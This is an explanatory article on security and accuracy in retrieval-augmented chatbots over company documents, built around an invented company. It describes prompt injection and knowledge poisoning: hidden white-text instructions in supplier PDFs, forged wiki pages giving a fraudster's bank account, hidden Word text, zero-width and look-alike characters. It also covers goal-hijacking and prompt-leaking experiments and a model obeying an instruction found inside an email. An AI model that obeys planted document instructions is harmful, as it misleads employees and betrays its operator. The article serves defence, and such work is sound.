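# Prompt injection and grounding errors in retrieval-augmented chatbots over internal documentation

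## How a documentation chatbot finds and writes its answers

A documentation chatbot answers questions from an organisation's own documents, such as its policies, technical notes and contracts. It is usually built with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program searches the documents for text relevant to the question and a large language model writes the answer from the results. Language models are trained on mostly public text collected before a certain date, which leaves out material such as a company's expense rules, so retrieval supplies that text when somebody asks.

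Retrieval also lets a person who can get text into the collection influence the answers, by planting an instruction for the model to follow (prompt injection) or a false statement for it to repeat (knowledge poisoning). The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man lists "document chat", asking a model questions about internal documents, among the uses that a poisoned document can manipulate. The chatbot can also answer wrongly without an attack if the search finds an outdated page or the model misreads a good one.

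The example throughout is an invented company with 2,000 employees. Its chatbot searches the policy handbook, the engineering wiki, closed support tickets, and PDFs that suppliers send in. Employees ask the chatbot how many days they have to file an expense claim. The current policy allows 30, but an old wiki page that nobody deleted lists 90. Employees also ask which bank account to use when paying a certain supplier, and a fraudster wants the chatbot to give them the fraudster's account instead.

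### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They used Wikipedia as their document collection, but the steps carry over to a company handbook with few changes.

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits every document into passages, the units that the search will later return. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each, without overlap. Passage length is a compromise because long passages disperse the model's attention and short ones break up the sense of the text, as Mu, Hu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey of the field's security problems. A cut in the wrong place can also separate a sentence from context it needs. Suppose the company's old wiki page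 opens with a line marking it as superseded, and the sentence about 90 days comes 400 words further down. The sentence lands in a different passage, and the model receives it without the warning.

An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that texts on similar matters lie close together. The index stores these lists next to the passages themselves. When a question arrives, the system makes an embedding of it too and ranks the passages by how close they lie to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding **q** and the passage's embedding **p**:

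$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the top of the fraction. The bottom is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. This example uses embeddings with two invented entries each, so the calculation is easy to do by hand. The expense question has the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5.

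| Passage | Embedding | Length | Dot product with question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wiki page: 90 days to file a claim | (8, 15) | 17 | 84 | 84 / (5 × 17) = 0.99 |
| Current policy: 30 days to file a claim | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
| Closed ticket: receipt upload fails | (12, 5) | 13 | 56 | 56 / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| Supplier PDF: invoice payment terms | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.60 |

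The system passes the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, to the model. With k = 3, the model gets both the 90-day page and the 30-day policy, but not the supplier PDF. With k = 1, it would get only the 90-day page. The ranking formula doesn't account for a passage's age, author or truth, so an old page written in the words an employee would use can easily outrank a policy written by lawyers.

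Lewis and colleagues ranked by the dot product alone, which on the invented numbers would lift the support ticket above the current policy. The two measures give the same order if every embedding has length 1. Builders today also tend to add two refinements that Mu and colleagues describe. A second model re-ranks the first batch of results more carefully, and a "hybrid" search combines embeddings with ordinary word matching. The 2020 results already gave a reason to use word matching. Replacing the learned retriever with BM25, a standard method that scores shared words, cut accuracy on one set of general questions from 44.0% to 31.8%, but raised it slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%, on a fact-checking task full of proper names. Questions about a named supplier are probably more like the fact-checking task.

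The chatbot's software next assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before answering: the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages, the question, and any earlier conversation. To join a question to a passage, Lewis and colleagues "simply concatenate them", that is, they put one after the other in a single string. Their model read only one passage at a time, however. In one of their two versions it computed the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* from each passage *z* separately, then weighted each result by the passage's own retrieval probability and added them up:

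$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

In the pipeline that Mu and colleagues describe, the question and all the retrieved passages go into one prompt. This lets the model combine facts from several pages, but it also means that one passage can change how the model interprets the others. For example, a planted page with a notice that the expense policy has been withdrawn can mislead the model even if the policy itself ranks higher in the search results.

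Finally, the model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. If the operator has instructed it to cite sources, the model also writes the citations, usually as passage labels that the chat window turns into links. Because citations are generated like the rest of the answer, a citation may point to a passage that does not support the sentence it follows.

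### Grounded is not the same as correct

Lewis and colleagues tested how closely a model's answers follow its index by swapping one index for another. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and had the same model name the holders, once with a Wikipedia index from each date. With matching dates, it got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. It got 4% right when it used the 2016 index to name the 2018 leaders, and 12% when it used the 2018 index to name the 2016 leaders. Lewis and colleagues rightly counted this as a strength, since an operator can update the chatbot by replacing documents, without retraining. They also noted that such a memory is "human-writable". A company can therefore correct its expense policy overnight, but a stale or forged page can also determine the answer.

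An answer is *grounded* when the retrieved passages support its claims, and *correct* when its claims are true. An answer can be either one without the other. For example, "You have 90 days", with a link to the old wiki page, is grounded but wrong. "You have 30 days" is correct but ungrounded if the search returned only the support ticket and the model used a figure common in its training data.

A model can sometimes answer correctly even when no retrieved passage contains the answer. Lewis and colleagues found that their system did so in 11.8% of such cases on Natural Questions, a standard test set. This is useful for general knowledge, but a correct answer about company policy would be luck. The same model might well tell staff they have 30 days when their firm allows 60.

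This distinction limits automatic checks. A program that compares an answer with its passages will flag "30 days", which was correct only by luck, and accept the incorrect "90 days" because a passage supports it. It will also accept the fraudster's account number if the answer cites the page the fraudster wrote.

### An obeyed instruction, a planted falsehood, an honest mistake

The fraudster can go about it in two quite different ways.

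Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. For example, a supplier's PDF might contain an instruction, hidden from human readers in white type on a white background, for any AI system that processes the file to give a particular account number for that supplier. When an employee asks which account to use, the search returns the passage and the model gives that number.

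The other approach is to deceive the employee through the model. The fraudster gets a page into the wiki stating, in ordinary business prose, that the supplier changed banks in March and that payments now go to the account below. The page contains no hidden text or instructions to the model, which reads it and reports what it says, as it was built to do. Placing false content in the index so that the chatbot retrieves it and repeats it as fact is called knowledge poisoning. Mu and colleagues identify two conditions that the planted text must meet. It must be close enough to the target question to enter the top-k, and the model must then rely on it over any other information it has.

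Research on knowledge poisoning is about as old as the chatbots. *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting it, describes two attacks. Zhong and colleagues (2023) altered planted passages to bring them closer to a set of training queries. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) treats the choice of planted text as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to make the chatbot give an answer the attacker has chosen.

The two attacks need separate defenses. A filter that looks for instructions inside documents would miss the forged wiki page, which contains none. Checking the page against the finance department's own supplier records might expose the false account, but it would not stop an instruction with another aim, such as leaking data. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data.

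The chatbot can get the expense question wrong without a fraudster's involvement. The old page ranks first, the model reports 90 days, an employee files on day 60, and finance rejects the claim. No security tool would have raised an alarm. Other unintentional errors occur when the right passage misses the top-k results, when the model misreads a passage it received, or when the index lacks the answer and the model produces one anyway. Lewis and colleagues warned early on that any external knowledge source "will probably never be entirely factual".

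### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of the attack in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to print a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" (the phrase had appeared on Twitter that May) and explained why the attack was a serious problem. Developers were building products by adding users' text to a prompt written in advance, so any user could write text that changed the task. Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment firm's bot, built to reply cheerfully to posts about remote work, to reveal its instructions and make threats.

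In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published that November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks succeed. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and added short handwritten attacks meant either to make the model print a string of the attacker's choosing ("goal hijacking") or to make it reveal the operator's instructions ("prompt leaking"). Against the most capable GPT-3 version they tried, hijacking succeeded 58.6% of the time and leaking 23.6%. Hijacking succeeded only 13.8% of the time against the smallest version, perhaps because that model was worse at following instructions of any kind. OpenAI has long since retired these models, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

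In all of these attacks, the attacker types the instructions into the chatbot, which makes them *direct* prompt injection. For the company's chatbot, the attacker would be an employee typing manipulative instructions into the chat window. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker can, without using the chatbot, put instructions into a text that the system will retrieve later when somebody else asks a question. They named this *indirect* prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion tools. Most of their cases involve web pages and emails, but they also list systems that retrieve "personal or documentation files" as possible targets.

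In an indirect injection the user is the victim, whereas in a direct attack the user works against the operator. The employee who asks about the bank account has typed nothing unusual and sees an answer that looks like any other.

### Why the model cannot simply ignore instructions in documents

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that documents are only reference material. Database software solved a similar problem long ago. Careless websites used to paste visitors' input straight into commands written in SQL, the language databases use, so a visitor could type a command into a name field. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if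 not impossible, with the current design of language models.

The model receives the operator's rules, the employee's question and the supplier's PDF as one sequence of text, which it then continues. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C observes that the model makes no distinction between data and instructions, and that there is "only ever 'next token'". David C therefore thinks it very possible that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

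*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with an operator's task *s*, a document *d* and a request *x*. The model should carry out *x* if it appears at the end of the task, but not if it appears at the start of the document. If the system merely joins its inputs, the model receives the same string, *s* + *x* + *d*, both times. It cannot behave differently in the two cases, because nothing in the string records whether *x* came from the task or the document.

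Working chatbots do somewhat more than join strings. They put markers around each part, and developers train models to give the markers weight. To find out how much this achieves, Zverev and colleagues wrote 9,160 test cases. In one, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the stray request is for the name of a group of crows. If the word "murder" turns up in the output, the model has answered the request. The score counts how often a model ignores the request when it sits in the data, out of the cases in which it answers the same request among its instructions:

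$$\text{separation}=\frac{\text{answered in the instructions, ignored in the data}}{\text{answered in the instructions}}$$

For example, a hypothetical model that answers 80 of 100 requests when they are placed in its instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are placed in the data, scores 20/80, or 0.25. None of the models tested achieved high separation, even though the prompt for GPT-4, for one, explicitly told it never to treat the data as instructions. Better prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may well score higher.

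*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why role markers do not fully determine whom a model registers as speaking. The researchers examined models' internal states after wrapping identical web text in each of five role markers, to separate the effect of the marker from that of the writing. Markers and writing style fed the same internal features, and when the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. A model can therefore register a passage in the supplier's PDF as an employee's request if it sounds like one, even though markers label it a document.

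This can go wrong without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues gave Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the role of an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it to summarise one. The email was a friendly note about a team-building event, and its sender asked for a quick confirmation. The model sent the confirmation. The invented company's index contains a lot of similar text. Closed tickets consist largely of requests, and much of an engineering wiki is instructions to restart or delete things, all written in good faith for human readers.

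## Listing who can write to the index, who can ask, and what the chatbot can do

Anyone who can get text into the index may be able to influence the chatbot's answers. A threat model lists who those people are, what harm they could do and which controls would stop them. It is best to write one before building the chatbot, when it is still easy to leave out a document collection. Removing a collection later takes it away from people who rely on it.

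Work on a documentation chatbot can begin by listing the sources and who can change them, the groups of users and what they may read, and the outputs and what each can reach.

### Writers, askers and outputs

The people who can change a source usually outnumber the people responsible for it. In the invented company, a handful of HR staff edit the policy handbook, but all 2,000 employees can edit the engineering wiki. The support tickets also look internal, but the helpdesk software opens one for every email it receives and keeps the text, so anyone who knows the address can write to the index. Supplier PDFs come from outside the company, and a fraudster posing as a supplier can send one. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison traces the attack on Microsoft's Copilot to an email from an outsider.

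Text can also reach the index indirectly. If an employee copies a supplier's description of its services from a web form into the wiki, the page history shows the employee's name even though the supplier wrote the text. The list should therefore name the original writer. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planted document remains in use until somebody finds and removes it, so the list should also name someone who would notice a bad change.

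The builder lists which documents each group of askers may already open without the chatbot. The company's contractors may read the wiki but not salary reviews. If the chatbot searches with a single account that can open everything, it will search the salary reviews even when a contractor asks the question. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide to AI systems that act on a user's behalf, warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and advises security teams to check on whose behalf the system acts. Askers are also possible attackers, because a contractor could try to extract private documents through the chat window.

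An output's reach depends on its form. Plain text on a screen reaches only the person reading it. A link can carry private data in its address to the server it points to when someone clicks it, and an image can do the same without a click if the chat window loads images automatically. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, counts both as ways to steal data. A saved file reaches everyone who can open the folder. If the company indexes that folder, the chatbot may later retrieve a wrong answer about expenses saved there and use it as evidence for another answer. A tool call, such as one that updates supplier records, can affect whatever the tool's permissions allow.

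### Four places to attack

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 135 studies by the point in the pipeline where an attack or a defence operates. They distinguish four "attack surfaces":

- Poisoning before retrieval puts harmful content into the documents.
- Manipulating retrieval alters the question, the ranking or the search model so that the attacker's preferred passages reach the language model.
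- Exploiting the context uses retrieved text to give the model instructions.
- Extracting private knowledge means using questions to recover protected documents, or to find out whether the index contains them.

For each of these surfaces, they consider attacks on three properties that computer security has long tried to protect. An attack on integrity makes the chatbot give an answer or take an action that the attacker chose. An attack on availability makes it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. An attack on confidentiality reveals private content. The cases in this table are invented for the company.

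| Attack surface | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning before retrieval | A forged wiki page gives the fraudster's account as the supplier's | A planted page leads the chatbot to refuse expense questions | A forged page lists a confidential report as public, and the chatbot quotes the report |
| Manipulating retrieval | A tampered embedding model ranks the fraudster's page first | The tampered model returns irrelevant passages, so the chatbot finds no answer | A contractor alters the search request to include HR's folder |
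| Exploiting the context | Hidden text in a PDF makes the model give the fraudster's account | Hidden text makes the model decline all questions about a supplier | Hidden text makes the model put salary data in a link |
| Extracting private knowledge | – | – | A contractor pieces together a salary review from many small questions |

One attack can cross several surfaces. The PDF with hidden text must enter the index before it can influence the model, so it involves both poisoning and the context. Xu and colleagues classify each study by the first point at which the attacker acts. This puts 42 of their 64 attack studies under poisoning and only one, the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, under exploiting the context. Attacks through the context are therefore more common than that count suggests. Xu and colleagues found only four defence studies for poisoning. A builder should record every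 surface an attack crosses, because the attack might be stopped at any of them.

The threat model should also note whether the attacker needs to know the question in advance. The fraudster can guess that somebody will ask for the supplier's account number. Someone who wants to damage that supplier's reputation has to influence the answers to whatever employees ask about it. Nearly half of the attack studies (31 of 64) involve an open-ended aim like this, so checking the chatbot against a fixed list of sensitive questions would miss many attacks.

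Palanisamy and colleagues point out that, after the search, the software selects, orders and shortens passages to fit the context. An attacker who plants several long, relevant-looking pages can crowd out the real policy, even though each page looks harmless on its own.

The table doesn't cover the old wiki page with the 90-day limit, because nobody planted it. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave ordinary quality failures out of their survey, but the company's threat model needs extra lines for outdated pages, missing documents and misreadings.

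### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In a system with all three, a planted instruction can make the model fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The company's chatbot would have all three as soon as it indexed HR documents and supplier PDFs and displayed clickable links, even without an email tool.

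Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to systems that can act. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a supplier's record. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, for example a person's approval. A new session counts separately only if it starts with an empty context, because otherwise the planted text would carry over.

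Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's private mail. The developer can restrict the assistant to mail from trusted senders, which removes [A]. Running the assistant in a test environment without real data removes [B]. The developer can restrict [C] by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

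Removing [A] from the company's chatbot would mean indexing only documents by authors the company trusts. Meta similarly suggests filtering an internal coding agent's data by author. The hard part is deciding whom to trust. A wiki that 2,000 people can edit is probably trustworthy enough for the canteen's opening hours but not for bank details.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because his own trifecta covers only data theft. He later updated the post with an objection that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as "safe", although it can do harm even without private data. For example, a chatbot that could read supplier PDFs and edit the wiki, but had no access to confidential data, could copy the fraudster's account number onto a wiki page for everyone to find.

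### A read-only chatbot can pass both tests and still mislead

Suppose the company builds a cautious version of the chatbot that displays only plain text, without links or images, and has no tools and saves no files. It still reads private documents and supplier PDFs, but it cannot send data out or change anything, so it avoids the lethal trifecta and satisfies the Rule of Two.

An employee who asks for the supplier's bank account can still get the fraudster's number and make the payment, even though the chatbot itself changes no state. A citation could make matters worse, since Palanisamy and colleagues warn that readers may take it as proof that the answer is correct. Meta acknowledges that its rule is not sufficient against hallucinations, an agent's mistakes or misinformation in a response. It counts misinformation among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, which seems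 to understate the risk for a chatbot that people consult before paying invoices.

The cautious version could also show a contractor somebody else's salary review if its search account has too much access, even without an attacker or an outside connection. Both rules are worth applying, but on their own they deal mainly with theft and unauthorised actions.

### Checking the lists against OWASP's ten risks

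A builder can look for gaps in the three lists by checking them against the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation for software security. The current edition was published in August, and all ten entries apply to some extent.

The list of sources should cover four of OWASP's top 10 risks for LLM applications: prompt injection (ranked first), supply chain (fourth), data and model poisoning (fifth), and vector and embedding weaknesses (ninth). The forged wiki page fits best under the ninth, which, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, includes poisoning retrieval results. Supply chain covers third-party models, such as an embedding model the company downloads.

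Three entries concern the people who can ask questions. Sensitive information disclosure (second) includes the contractor who sees a salary review. Unbounded consumption (sixth) would apply if an employee's script ran up a huge bill. Hidden context exposure (eighth) concerns the operator's instructions and other text that users are not meant to see. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover this text, so it should not contain passwords. It also should not be the only means of enforcing permissions, so salary reviews should be kept out of contractors' search results even if the model is told not to discuss salaries with them.

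The remaining entries belong with the outputs. Excessive agency (third) means giving the system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Misinformation (seventh) covers wrong answers credible enough for people to act on, including the 90-day answer. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, explains that improper output handling (tenth) now explicitly includes software that automatically fetches images or other material named in an answer.

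OWASP's ranking is a poor guide to this chatbot's priorities. Three quarters of each score came from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents. Misinformation came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed the attacks. Either way, misinformation should rank near the top for a read-only chatbot.

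### Removing a source or a tool

The company can now bring its lists together, with one line for each source:

| Source | Possible writer | Worst outcome | First control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy handbook | HR editors, or someone using an editor's stolen password | Employees follow a false policy | A second person approves every change |
| Engineering wiki | All 2,000 employees | A forged or outdated page determines an answer about payments or expenses | Use only the handbook and finance records for these questions |
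| Closed support tickets | Employees, and anyone who emails the helpdesk | An outsider's instruction makes the model leak private data | Index only the solutions written by helpdesk staff |
| Supplier PDFs | Suppliers, and anyone posing as one | An employee pays a fraudster | Leave the PDFs out of the index |

None of these controls is a filter that scans documents for suspicious instructions. Such a filter may be useful as an addition, but it will miss some attacks. Suppose it catches 95% of planted instructions, and the fraudster sends 20 PDFs, each worded differently. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

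$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

These numbers are only an illustration, but Willison notes that vendors often advertise a 95% detection rate, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. Leaving supplier PDFs out of the index stops a fraudster from using that route for hidden instructions or plain lies, however they are worded.

Removing the chatbot's ability to edit supplier records similarly prevents changes caused by either planted instructions or the model's own mistakes. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the data-theft flaws he had collected, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. OWASP recommends assuming that attackers will eventually get the model to follow their instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

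If the company removes supplier PDFs from the index, employees who need a delivery clause will have to open the PDF themselves. Some might copy the text into the wiki instead, which would put the supplier's words back into the index under a colleague's name. The company can estimate how many searches the removal would affect from its existing search logs. If only 2% of searches lead to supplier PDFs (an invented figure), the added safety is worth the inconvenience, because outsiders can write to those files so easily. The chatbot probably needs the wiki for far too many answers to drop it, so the company has to control what goes into it.

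## Controlling which documents enter the index

Although every employee can write to the company's wiki, the company can choose which pages the chatbot searches and under what conditions.

### An admission procedure

The first control to set up is an allow-list, which limits the indexing program to folders, wiki spaces and ticket queues that somebody has approved by name. If the program instead crawls everything its account can open, minus a list of exceptions, it will pick up each new folder that anyone creates, including one where a colleague saves email attachments.

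Each document also needs an owner and an expiry date, after which its passages drop out of the search results unless the owner confirms that the text is still correct. The wiki page with the 90-day limit stayed in the index because nobody was responsible for deleting it. A twelve-month expiry would have prompted someone in finance to check it or removed it from the search results. This rule can fail too. An owner who gets 50 reminders in one morning will confirm them all unread, and a good page can vanish while its owner is on leave. Pages with amounts or account numbers should have short expiry periods, while the canteen's page can have one of several years.

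The index should store a trust level with every passage, because the search returns passages and not whole documents. The software sets the level from the way the text arrived (which system, which account) and never from what the text claims about itself. For a question about payments, it can then exclude everything below the highest level before it ranks anything. An invented register for the company might begin like this:

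| Document | Owner | Expires | Trust level | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense policy | HR | After 12 months | High: a second editor approves changes | Main |
| Wiki page on restarting the build server | Build team | After 6 months | Medium: any employee can edit it | Main |
| Solution from a closed ticket | Helpdesk | After 6 months | Medium: helpdesk staff wrote it | Main |
| Supplier's delivery terms | Purchasing | When the contract ends | Low: an outsider wrote it | External |

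The last row applies only if the purchasing team needs the supplier PDFs. In that case, the PDFs can go in a separate index for external material, which the chatbot searches only when an employee chooses "supplier documents". This keeps a supplier's text away from questions about expenses.

New and changed pages from low-trust sources wait until a person has read them. Suppose 400 pages change on a typical day and 5% of them come from such sources:

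$$400\times 0.05=20$$

At three minutes a page, reviewing 5% of the 400 pages would take an hour, whereas reading all of them would take 20 hours. These figures are illustrative, and the 5% assumes that the company gives ordinary wiki edits a medium level. If it moved the whole wiki to the low level, pages would probably enter the queue faster than reviewers could read them. Pages should stay out of the index while they are in the queue. If they went live automatically after two days, an attacker could get a page in by submitting more than the reviewers could read in that time.

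For bank details, reading is not enough, and the reviewer also has to check the finance department's records.

### An early audit of a documentation chatbot

In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits examined a chatbot that had almost none of these controls. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* covers an open-source support chatbot for users of Apache Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs. Its developers documented it as a model for others to copy. It drew on official manuals, discussions from the code-hosting site GitHub, threads from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and code that users had submitted. The chatbot treated all of these sources as equally authoritative, except that it skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower.

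The most severe flaw was that Ask Astro never removed a document from its index when the original disappeared. An attacker who knew the indexing schedule could use several fake accounts to post a whole discussion just before an indexing run, then delete it afterward. Forum moderators would find nothing, but the chatbot would keep using the text. The invented company has the same problem if its helpdesk deletes a fraudulent email but the index keeps a copy.

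Trail of Bits recommended promptly updating the index whenever a source document is changed or deleted, but did not think this was enough. Forum moderators have their own aims, so the chatbot's operator must also have people review the index itself and record what they change.

Another flaw let attackers forge an author's name. The software joined each GitHub discussion into one string, with the title, date and author as ordinary text. A commenter could type the same layout into a comment and invent an entire thread, including statements from the vendor's staff. Telling the model to prefer official authors would have made the forgery more effective. A faulty clean-up rule, meant to strip standard phrases, also let a commenter remove earlier parts of a discussion. The project has since fixed these bugs, but they show why the trust level belongs in a separate field that the document's text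 cannot alter.

The auditors also found a bug in the software that Ask Astro used to query its database. An attacker could use a specially written question to retrieve documents from a second collection in the same database. The bug was harmful only where an organisation kept public and internal collections together. The database's developers fixed that bug too, but it is safer for the company to run its external index on a separate database with separate credentials than to rely on a label inside a shared one.

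### What the reviewer sees and what the parser extracts

A reviewer looks at a page, but the index receives text that a parser extracts from the file, and the two can differ considerably. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a Word document in which a passage formatted as hidden falsely claims a security certification. A person who opens the file in the default view does not see the claim, but two widely used parsers, markitdown and python-docx, extract it as ordinary text, and the model cannot distinguish it from the rest.

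Parsers can also lose text that the reviewer did see. In another case from *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, a manual gives a pressure limit outside the main body, and a parser that reads only the body drops it. The model then summarises the manual without the limit, and the summary doesn't show that anything is missing. Headers, footnotes, text boxes and tracked insertions can disappear in the same way. This can happen without an attacker. If the company marks old documents "superseded" in the page header, the parser may remove the only sign that they are out of date.

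White type is not the only way to hide text in PDFs and web pages. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists switched-off layers, fully transparent letters, text underneath an image and text beyond the edge of the visible page, which ChatGPT still read in a test. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) adds comments in a web page's source code and altered fonts, which make the letter on the screen differ from the character stored in the file. A supplier's PDF could therefore display one account number and give the parser another. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) points out that the meaning can also change without hidden text. For example, a parser that reads a table in the wrong order might put one supplier's account next to another supplier's name.

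Comparing the parser's output with the visible page catches white text as well as the other tricks, which a filter for white text would miss. A program renders each page as an image at normal reading size, extracts the words with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares them with the parser's text. Any words found only in the parser's text were hidden from the reviewer. The comparison also reveals visible words that were lost before indexing. Because OCR makes mistakes, the program has to tolerate small differences in prose, but it should hold back any file in which the numbers differ between the two versions.

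The company could also index the OCR text itself, so that the model receives only what a person could have seen. This is reasonable for supplier PDFs if somebody checks the digits. For the 20 pages a day that a person reads anyway, a simpler remedy is to show the reviewer the extracted text next to the page. File comments and metadata, such as the author and keyword fields, should stay out of the index unless the reviewer sees them too.

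Even then, a reviewer would miss some hidden characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no width and letters from different alphabets that look identical. Normalising the text means converting such variants to one form before indexing. A standard method, NFKC, replaces full-width letters with ordinary ones, and a separate step deletes zero-width and control characters. NFKC does not change a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like a Latin one, so the program also needs a table of look-alikes. Deleting every zero-width character damages text in Persian and several Indian languages, where some of these characters are part of ordinary spelling. A company with documents in those languages should flag the characters for review instead.

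### How much cleaning the text helps

Guo and Wei (2026) measured the effect of these steps in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, has 6,200 pages styled as social media posts, with instructions planted by five methods, and a harmless counterpart for each page. The chatbot retrieved five passages by default and answered with one of four open models, the largest being Llama 3 70B. Its prompt already included a rule against following instructions in the retrieved text.

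They tested three defences. Sanitising removes hidden and off-screen elements from a page's code and leaves the visible text. Normalising treats Unicode as described above. "Attribution-gated" answering requires a citation in every sentence, and the model must rewrite any that lack one. The table gives the attack success rate, defined here as the percentage of questions for which the model followed the planted instruction.

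| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitised | Normalised | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sections of the page | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions (alt text) | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Labels for screen readers (ARIA) | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

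Normalising mainly affects zero-width characters, which sanitising hardly affects, so a builder needs both. The delay is small, since sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a median response time of about one second and normalising added 5. Using both lowered the share of questions the chatbot could answer by only about two percentage points.

Small differences in the table are unreliable because Guo and Wei used an automatic detector to judge whether the model had obeyed, and it tended to miss cases where the model obeyed in a paraphrase spread over several sentences. They checked the detector against human labels on a reported 1,200 answers, though their hits and misses add up to 1,400. The drop from 24.9% to 4.7% is far too large for this kind of error to explain.

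Of the attacks that still succeeded, 49% used visible instructions in the body of the page. Another 31% hid odd characters inside code samples, where normalising can miss them, which matters for an engineering wiki. In the remaining 20%, the user's question happened to resemble the planted task. The citation rule was the most useful defence against visible instructions and cut their success by 78%.

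Guo and Wei also planted instructions in 2,350 real blog posts, forum threads and product documents. They then tried a set of adaptive attacks, which raised the success rate from 22.7% to 28.9% without defences and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences in place. They left attackers who know the chatbot's full prompts to future work, so such attackers might succeed more than 5.4% of the time even against all the defences.

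The success rate in the table counts only instructions that the model followed, so it leaves out simple false statements, such as those in the forged wiki page. All three defences would let that page through, because its text is visible, uses ordinary characters and gives the model something to cite.

The same difficulty appears throughout the research that Xu and colleagues surveyed. Many filters look for poisoned passages that are oddly worded or out of place, but recent attacks use fluent text that fits the collection. Xu and colleagues suggest that defences rely instead on a text's provenance, its effect across many questions, or its influence on the answer.

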